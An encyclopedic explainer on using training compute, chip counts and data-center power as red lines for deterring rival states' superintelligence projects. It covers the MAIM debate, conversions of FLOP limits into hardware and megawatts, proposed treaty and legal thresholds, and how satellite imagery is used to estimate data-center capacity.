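# Training compute and cluster size as triggers for deterring rival AI projects

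## Why a deterrence threat needs something a rival can observe

A compute trigger is a proposed deterrence rule under which a government would treat a measured amount of computing as grounds for acting against a rival state's AI project. "Compute" can mean the processing work chips do or their capacity to do it. The usual measures are the number of operations used to train a model, the number of AI chips in one place and the electricity a data center draws. A threshold is a stated value of one of these quantities, such as 100 megawatts, and it becomes a trigger when a state attaches a deterrent response to it. Writers on deterrence usually call a trigger a red line.

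The proposal belongs to a debate about whether the United States and China can keep each other from building superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They described a regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back.

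### The threat of sabotage

Under MAIM, the United States and China each threaten the other and face the same threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the logic in three steps, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Second, China attacks American AI development, or threatens to, rather than wait. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these steps rough odds of 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which makes about a 25 percent chance that the dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. The odds are one analyst's judgment, but they show that even a reader sympathetic to the argument doubts each step.

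Delaney's list of means escalates from cyberattacks on training runs to covert damage to fiber-optic cables and grid connections, then to missile strikes and even nuclear detonations. A state would presumably start with the milder means and leave its rival time to stop.

A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts first, when it comes to see a rival's project as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress this difference in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, and it matters a great deal for triggers. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake, but nothing in AI development resembles one, according to Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They ask at what level of AI a country should act if the leading country creeps toward superintelligence. A government that means to strike first has to judge an unfinished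 project from abroad, and the project's owner has to be able to guess what that judgment will be, so both need some sign they can observe.

### Compute as the sign

An intelligence service is unlikely to be able to observe a model's growing capabilities from outside, but it can look for the machines that train the model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. The similar-looking FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of one or more chips. A slow set of chips running for a year can therefore reach the same total as a fast set running for a month.

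Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used AI processor) that would match their total processing speed. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job.

Developers use the chips for pretraining, post-training and inference. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, a model learns from a large body of data. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text. Post-training shapes or extends the pretrained model. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic signal rewards successful attempts. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, for a customer or for the developer's own research. A count of training FLOP excludes inference, although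 the same chips can do both training and inference.

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models because it lets a developer use a larger model, more data or both. A language model stores what it learns in parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter for each text fragment in the data, so a model with 400 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion fragments takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. As model size and data grow, the model's prediction errors fall along a smooth and fairly predictable curve, and better prediction has generally brought better performance on practical tasks. The returns diminish steeply, however, and each step up in capability takes "multiplicatively more compute", according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. An observer who cannot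 measure capability directly can therefore use compute as a proxy. Compute is also useful because a developer must assemble the hardware before the capability exists.

Compute is a loose proxy for capability. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six months. This doesn't refute the link between compute and capability, because national totals are a poor guide to any single training run and Chinese developers save effort by following American ones. But it suggests that a strategist who compared the two countries by chips alone would badly misjudge how far apart their models are.

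### Three tests for a red line

In April 2025 David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence, drew up a checklist for judging MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the essay in which he published it, draws on general deterrence theory for seven conditions:

1. The other side cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
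2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The cost it threatens exceeds what the other side could gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

The first three concern the line itself, and a compute trigger has to pass them before the threatening state's weapons or resolve matter. Abecassis directed them at MAIM as originally described. They give mixed results when applied to compute.

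A limit of 10^26 FLOP on any training run passes the first test only if no project can gain a decisive advantage while staying below it. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, and a project might get there under the limit through better algorithms, heavy spending on inference, or distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lower limit would block more of these routes. The test requires only that dangerous projects cross the limit, even if harmless ones cross it too, so a ban on every data center in the world would pass. But a very low limit would do worse on other parts of the checklist. A state would have to convince its rival that it would attack a building that may only be serving chatbots, and the rival would be less willing to comply because it would have to give up a great deal of ordinary commerce.

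Compute looks easier to monitor than any measure of what a model can do. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that builders cannot easily put them underground. Wildeford and Delaney are less confident. They think advances in distributed computing, or concealed sites, might let a project proceed in relative secrecy, and that a rival who sees the project may still misjudge how dangerous its product is. The worry about secrecy concerns future engineering, so it does not contradict Hendrycks and Khoja's description of present hardware, but the risk of misjudgment applies now. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* names compute, chips and data centers as the key observables, and still finds four separate problems with observation under MAIM. FLOP is also hard to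 observe directly, because the total for a training run is in the developer's own records and outsiders must estimate it from the buildings, chips and power lines they can see.

The monitoring test matters because, as Abecassis points out, the original proposal is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spying alone. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, and if it needs inspections to detect the violation, it must already have secured the inspections that the threat was supposed to win. Abecassis says states could avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but he thinks other states would have reason to resist such threats as blackmail. Basing threats on large concentrations of chips would be a less alarming solution,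 to the extent that foreigners can find them without the owner's consent.

A numerical threshold seems to pass the third test because it is easy to state, but it is harder to convey why crossing it would justify war. A government can put "10^26 FLOP" in a diplomatic note, though the two sides would still have to settle whether post-training counts and whether two linked sites make one cluster. A run of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP is about 2 percent larger than one of 0.99 × 10^26, and the resulting models would be practically indistinguishable. Delaney describes how a leading state could exploit this through salami slicing, adding chips and enlarging its training runs so gradually that no single increase prompts the other side to intervene. A published threshold specifies which increase must not happen, but it does not make that increase any more dangerous than the one before, and leaders on both sides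 would know this.

AI researchers see a similar tension in other kinds of red lines. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous AI research would work, and even the supporters expected trouble in practice. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared risk, in this case an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. This problem applies fully to a compute threshold, which is about as concrete as a red line can be.

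### An early line or a late one

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, where a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation of AI without human researchers. They distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research. They chose this line because they see no more plausible way for a country to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and because the same process could leave no state in control of the result. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival were visibly doing this.

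Abecassis objects that this is almost the latest point at which a state could react. Some people think such a process could run too fast for outsiders to identify it and respond. Even at a slower pace, acceptable uses of AI, such as autonomous software development, are only a short step from a decisive weapon. He also doesn't expect a clear starting point, because the help that AI gives to AI researchers grows smoothly. He thinks a slightly earlier trigger, the development of models that could do automated research, fails as well. Frontier models improve across many skills at once, so a better programming model is probably also a better AI researcher. Post-training can also raise a model's abilities considerably after its initial training. Developers themselves cannot predict exactly how good their next model will be, and a foreign government has to judge this from a distance.

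Abecassis therefore wants the lines drawn much earlier in development, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. His doubts about sabotage are another reason to draw them early. He expects attacks to delay a project, not end it, and cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, which by his account probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Such a delay is worth more when the target is years from its goal than when it is weeks away. He acknowledges that his version would forestall advanced AI altogether, whereas MAIM was meant to police its development, and that the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

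Hendrycks and Khoja answer objections about speed and precision. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough for a rival to act. But nobody has watched this process from start to finish, and a government that relied on the forecast would be depending on the slower estimates for its security. They also deny that deterrence requires exact lines fixed in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threat. Courts likewise enforce laws that depend on words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague to be useful, and give "AGI", artificial general intelligence, as an example. They expect talks between governments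 to clarify what each will tolerate, or a first mild act of sabotage to do so if talks fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that ambiguity can deter. Delaney offers a further case: no rule states exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. But the jet shows up on radar, and people in a city notice when the power goes out. In these cases the doubt is about how the defender will respond, not about whether the act happened. Such examples weaken the case for requiring clear communication, but monitoring is still just as necessary. Automated research could take place in the same buildings and on the same chips as ordinary research. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to learn what goes on inside. That may well be true, but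 a laboratory can tighten its security, which would make a late red line, drawn at automated research, much harder to monitor.

The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that a recursion might prove too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, and say that inspection and verification could then support earlier lines with wider margins. Abecassis would start with the early lines because outsiders can monitor them before anyone has agreed to inspections. Compute also matters if the line is drawn late. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argued that the whole scheme depends on states' ability to surveil and cripple projects that need vast, centralized compute. If AI came to need less compute, the commenter wrote, states that valued their mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize their chips anyway and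 disclose their number, location and use.

### No announced trigger

Such triggers have only been proposed. As far as public reporting up to late November 2026 shows, no government has announced that it would sabotage a rival's project for reaching a given amount of compute, however measured. Some laws use FLOP thresholds, but they regulate companies rather than threaten foreign states. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

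The United States and China have begun to discuss advanced AI, but the accounts cited here mention no limit on chips, power or training runs. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Later that month he said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) notes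 that no written statement from the talks included that understanding. Hendrycks and Khoja hoped that states would clarify their red lines in a forum of this kind, but neither government has publicly named one there.

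## Converting a FLOP limit into chips, megawatts and days

A rival government rarely knows the size of a model or how much data it read, so it has to estimate a training run's total FLOP from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

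Peak speed depends on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) a chip uses to represent each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A given model needs the same number of operations at either precision, but the chips finish them sooner at 8-bit. Most frontier training runs probably use 8-bit numbers, according to *Methodology*, the research institute Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates data center capacity.

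### Two worked examples

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, calculates how long 16 H100s would take to perform 10^22 FLOP. It assumes 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, which it describes as optimistic but realistic. Each chip has a peak of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 16 chips at half their peak deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, the same chips deliver 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s and need about 18 days.

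A limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times higher, but 10,000 H100s would reach it in about three days at the slower of these two rates and in 28 hours at the faster one. The 16 chips would need two years even at the faster rate.

Negotiators would also have to agree on how to count operations of different precision, because a developer could argue that two 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation. The MIRI draft uses the higher of the raw number of operations and their 16-bit equivalent, so a developer can't halve its total by switching to 8-bit.

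### From chips to megawatts

A data center needs more than twice the rated power of its AI chips. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, a newer generation than the H100, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, by 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The combined multiplier is 2.44. The last factor, 1.4, is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power (the power for computing equipment alone).

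An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. For H100 servers, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by 1.82 to include the other computing hardware, and it puts the average PUE of specialized AI facilities in 2023 at 1.14. Each H100 therefore needs about 1.45 kW at the level of the building, so 10,000 need about 14.5 MW and 16 need about 23 kW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, uses a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

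These figures are for capacity, and a data center rarely uses all of it. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site that draws 10 MW on average could therefore have a capacity of anywhere from 12.5 to 17 MW.

### Working backwards from a building

An outsider has to run these steps in reverse. Epoch AI often starts from the cooling equipment and estimates the IT power from how much heat it can remove. Dividing that power by the power each chip needs, including overheads, gives the number of chips, and multiplying by each chip's peak speed gives the site's peak FLOP/s. Calculating the total FLOP of a training run also requires the utilization and the duration, neither of which is visible from outside.

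The chip type is a large source of error. When Epoch AI doesn't know it, the institute infers it from estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after sale. A wrong guess can be costly, because the amount of compute that a megawatt supports varies a great deal:

- Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 480 per megawatt.
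- Google's site in Omaha has about 199,000 on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would be nearly 2,300 per megawatt.
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million on 824 MW in Epoch AI's database, or about 1,240 per megawatt.

An analyst who knew only Horinger's power and assumed it used the same chips as Abilene would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.6.

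The errors multiply even when the chip type is certain. Suppose an analyst's best estimate for a site is 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so the real number could easily be anywhere from 7,100 to 14,000. Suppose the analyst also can't tell 16-bit from 8-bit training, puts utilization between 40 and 50 percent, and knows only that the run lasted between one and three months. The total is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP if every uncertainty falls on the low side and about 1.1 × 10^26, nearly 15 times as much, if every one falls on the high side. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range includes the 10^25 threshold in European law and the 10^26 threshold in California's, so the analyst couldn't say with confidence whether the run had crossed either. The calculation also assumes that all the chips worked on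 a single run the whole time, when some may have been serving customers.

### Limits on FLOP, on speed and on power

A limit on total FLOP comes closest to what strategists worry about, because it measures the computation used to train one model. It doesn't count inference or account for better algorithms. Checking the total properly requires access to the developer's records or machines. Under the MIRI draft, before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to give an international technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A state that relies on the threat of sabotage has no inspectors at the site, so it can't check the total this way.

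A limit on FLOP/s applies to a cluster whether it is used for training, inference or anything else, but a permitted cluster can still reach any total number of FLOP if it runs long enough. An inspector can check compliance from an inventory of the chips. An outsider has to estimate the cluster's FLOP/s, but doesn't have to guess utilization or duration.

A cluster's capacity for training depends on more than the speed of its chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out that slow memory can leave fast chips idle, and that large runs also depend on how quickly chips exchange data. They find measures of memory and data exchange too complex and variable for a clear trigger, so they would use them in follow-up investigations. Chip counts also depend on which speed is used. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by 16-bit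 speed and Epoch AI by 8-bit speed, so their counts differ for any chip whose 8-bit speed isn't double its 16-bit speed.

Power is the easiest of these quantities for an outsider to check, at least above the detection floor, the smallest facility that outside observers can find reliably. But a fixed power limit allows more compute as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI assumes that FLOP/s per watt will grow by a factor of 1.26 each year for future systems. At that rate, a 100 MW limit would allow twice as many FLOP/s after three years. A limit on the number of chips also loosens over time, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for this, but only if the observer knows which chips the facility uses.

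To enforce a FLOP limit from outside, a government would in practice have to convert it into a limit on capacity, which means choosing the shortest run it is worried about. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a 90-day run, about 13,000 H100s in a facility of about 19 MW would be enough at the faster of the two rates used above. At the slower rate, a developer would need 33,000 chips and 47 MW. A cautious government would set the limit at 19 MW to avoid missing a violation. But the sites in Epoch AI's database range from under 50 MW of IT power to over 1,000 MW, so that limit would probably cover most of them. Stargate Abilene could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 28 hours if all its chips worked on one run at the faster rate. A capacity trigger would therefore apply to many ordinary commercial data centers, whether or not anyone was using them for a prohibited run.

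### Thresholds in published proposals

Four recent proposals set numerical limits on compute: Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "Compute Pause Button", *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). All four involve agreed rules with licensing or inspection. The table lists the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten compiled them, and adds two laws already in force for comparison.

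| Source | Total FLOP: prohibited above | Total FLOP: other duties above | Limit on speed or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 (approval and monitoring) | More than 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (license) | License above 10^17 FLOP/s, prohibited above 10^19 |
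| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (license) | License above 10^18 FLOP/s, prohibited above 10^20 |
| EU AI Act | None | 10^25 (notification and safety duties) | None |
| California's SB 53 | None | 10^26 (publication and reporting) | None |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is uncertain. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists 10^25 FLOP as a prohibition, but the earlier paper mentions it as an example of a proposed regulatory ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Scher and colleagues also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on the post-training of existing models.

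The strictest prohibition in the table sets a limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. The limits differ partly because the proposals have different aims, and partly because little is known about how much training would make a model dangerous. A government that picked one of these numbers as a trigger could not tell its rival that experts agree on it.

Dividing the limit on total FLOP by the limit on speed gives the least time in which a cluster within the speed limit could reach the prohibited total. Under Miotti and colleagues' numbers, 10^27 FLOP at 10^19 FLOP/s takes 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, even at full utilization. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the same total takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Both speed limits give inspectors time to notice a forbidden run, but Miotti and colleagues' limit gives them ten times as long. Aguirre's limit corresponds to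 between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision. Stargate Abilene is already ten to twenty times faster than that, if the whole site counts as one cluster.

### Why 10^24, 10^22 and 16 chips

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. How much compute would produce a dangerous model is just as uncertain, and they think a limit set too high could be catastrophic, so they set theirs low. They describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

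Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. They don't expect models trained below the limit with the algorithms of that time to be dangerous, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They cite arms control precedents for setting a cap below what states already have, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

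The 10^22 FLOP limit is meant to avoid restricting small projects. A run of that size would take 16 H100s about a week, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed the limit by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. Monitoring runs above the limit would also help the technical body notice if algorithms were improving despite the treaty's ban on research toward superintelligence.

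The 16-chip threshold makes the other two enforceable. Someone with 16 H100s outside the monitored sites could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. A lower threshold would restrict secret training further, but small groups of chips are very hard to find, and Scher and colleagues expect that finding even 16 would be challenging.

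This reasoning makes sense for a treaty but is harder to apply to a threat of sabotage. The 10^24 FLOP limit is based on 2025 algorithms, and the draft treaty protects it with the research ban, interviews with scientists and inspections. If a state adopted the limit without those protections, its safety margin would shrink as algorithms improved. The state would also have to detect runs that a large data center could finish within hours.

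Scher and colleagues cite another precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They see numerical caps as a way to avoid disputes over wording. But the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to verify the size of each other's explosions. Until then, each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from a distance, so a precise limit wasn't enough to settle whether the other was complying.

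### The European and Californian lines

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, and the model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless the developer shows otherwise. These rules began to apply in August 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without full parliamentary approval.

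California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The count includes later fine-tuning and modification, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. Every developer of a frontier model must publish transparency reports and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

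SB 53 was still in force in mid-November 2026, when *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) described it as the only one of the state's new AI laws that had so far placed such duties on frontier developers. But a federal executive order of December 2025 seeks to replace state rules with a uniform national policy, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53.

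The domestic thresholds work reasonably well because the developer counts the FLOP and the regulator can ask to see the figures. A mistake near the threshold also does little harm, since a company that wrongly believes it has passed 10^26 FLOP only publishes some reports it wasn't required to publish. A foreign government using the same threshold as a trigger would have to estimate the FLOP from outside, and a mistake could lead it to sabotage a data center that had broken no rule.

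## What satellites and power data reveal

A government that suspects a rival of crossing a compute threshold can gather some evidence without the rival's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, calls such methods "national technical means", a term from nuclear arms control, and contrasts them with inspections, which need the rival's approval. Spy agencies don't publish what they can see, so the best public guide is Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, which draws on commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. A major government should be able to match at least the satellite images.

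### Finding a site

Epoch AI often finds candidate data centers through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, then looks for the buildings in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

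From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts identify it by a combination of features. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so most modern AI data centers have rows of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, with fans on top. Backup generators stand in a line along the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open slab covered with electrical equipment, while in China a plain rectangular building often encloses it and only the cables show. The cooling units are especially helpful for finding large sites because, as Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, chillers on this scale are hard to hide.

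By late November 2026 the database covered 96 sites. Epoch AI estimated earlier that month that it had found 45 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. This estimate is a poor measure of what satellites can find, because Epoch concentrates on the biggest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. But Epoch also accepts that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. A government watching one rival could search that country much more thoroughly, though it might have fewer documents to guide it, since some countries publish far fewer permits than others.

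### From fans to megawatts

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, illustrates the calculation. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Seeing these details requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or better. Epoch AI enters the measurements into a statistical model, which it built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Analysts can check this estimate against a permit, which lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. That equals 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversion (3 gallons per minute for each ton of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton).

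The cooling system removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as computers, so its capacity lies between the building's IT power and its total power. Epoch AI assumes that peak total power is 1.2 times IT power for large cloud companies such as Google. With a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, the building's IT power should therefore be between about 175 MW (210.5 divided by 1.2) and 210 MW.

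Most estimates will be less accurate than the one for Omaha's towers. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its predictions were 77 to 118 percent of the other figures it had for comparison, such as power estimates based on the number of chips. This range probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI used the same reference data to tune the model after finding larger errors. The more cautious rule, that four in five estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, would give a range of 169 to 332 MW for the IT power of the whole Omaha site, with a central estimate of 237 MW.

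Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, some based on reports of the site's capacity and others on Epoch AI's own models of cooling and chips. The estimates ran from 139 to 190 MW, and the institute settled on 147 MW. The highest was 37 percent above the lowest, even though the site's developer, Crusoe, had published information on both power and chips. American air quality permits provide another check because they list the number and capacity of backup generators. But the largest AI data centers increasingly install too few generators to carry their full load, so an analyst who assumed full backup would underestimate the data centers' power.

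The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat, and calculated 1.5 GW. The analysts caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A misidentification that gave a plausible figure could easily go unnoticed, and in a standoff between governments it could lead one to misjudge whether a rival's site had crossed the threshold for action.

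Some large sites have no external cooling equipment to measure. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is the largest known AI data center by IT power, at 1,037 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, it has no external cooling infrastructure, like many other Amazon data centers. A campus of that size is easy to find, but analysts have to estimate its power from other evidence, including regulatory filings and third-party reporting. A foreign analyst looking at a similar site in a more secretive country would have much less evidence. Epoch AI expects designs without external cooling to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

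### From megawatts to chips

To convert a site's IT power into a number of chips, an analyst needs to know the chip type, which usually has to be inferred from commercial information. Epoch AI would assume Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025. For a Google site running in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPU v6e and TPU v7. Satellite images add little to this inference beyond the site's opening date.

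At Omaha, the type of chip matters more than the error in the power estimate. Epoch AI thinks the site contains four types of Google chip from three generations. It expects the site to gain 158 MW of IT power and 705,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Unless Google also replaces old chips, each added megawatt would supply more than five times as much compute as a megawatt there does now. Two halls with identical cooling towers could therefore differ fivefold in compute.

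### Signs that a site is running

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a better test for deterrence than Omaha, because foreigners are observing a site that uses Chinese chips. Epoch AI has followed its construction since crews began clearing land in October 2023. It judged the first building operational in June 2025 because the structure was complete and satellite images showed colored smears on some of the cooling fans. Satellites record different colors at slightly different times, so moving objects can leave such smears, which suggests that the fans were turning.

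In March 2026, water vapor was visible above some of the first building's cooling towers. Building 4 also had towers by then, but Epoch AI didn't count it because there was no vapor above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. Building 5 followed in August. Between May and August, the site's estimated IT power rose from 87 to 170 MW, and its compute rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

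Those dates are approximate because a building may have started up at any time since the previous clear image. Epoch AI's page lists only seven high-resolution images of Horinger. A government with its own satellites could take images more often, and a capacity trigger would require this because a site's capacity can apparently double in three months.

Thermal images offer more direct evidence of operation. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the company said the image showed which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active and which were dormant. SatVu was promoting its own product, but the principle is sound because equipment under load gives off heat.

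SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a thermal drone survey of a 50 MW data center hall with a reported opening date of October 2025. Cooling units covered the roof, but all of them were cold, so SynMax concluded that the hall had no power yet. An analyst who only counted the units would have credited the site with 50 MW of working capacity. However, drones can rarely be used to survey a rival state's data centers because they need access to its airspace.

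### The smallest site an outsider can find

All of these sites are far too big to miss. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the leading commercial projects are getting easier to spot. A state that feared a secret project would care more about how small a site it could detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten analyzed how much harder a data center is to detect as it gets smaller, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide it. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling for roughly 100 MW, which is hard to overlook. A site with 10,000 still needs tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled plant. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW and normally serves very large buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters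 have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, so its towers are far larger than a building that size would normally need, and an analyst can search for that mismatch.

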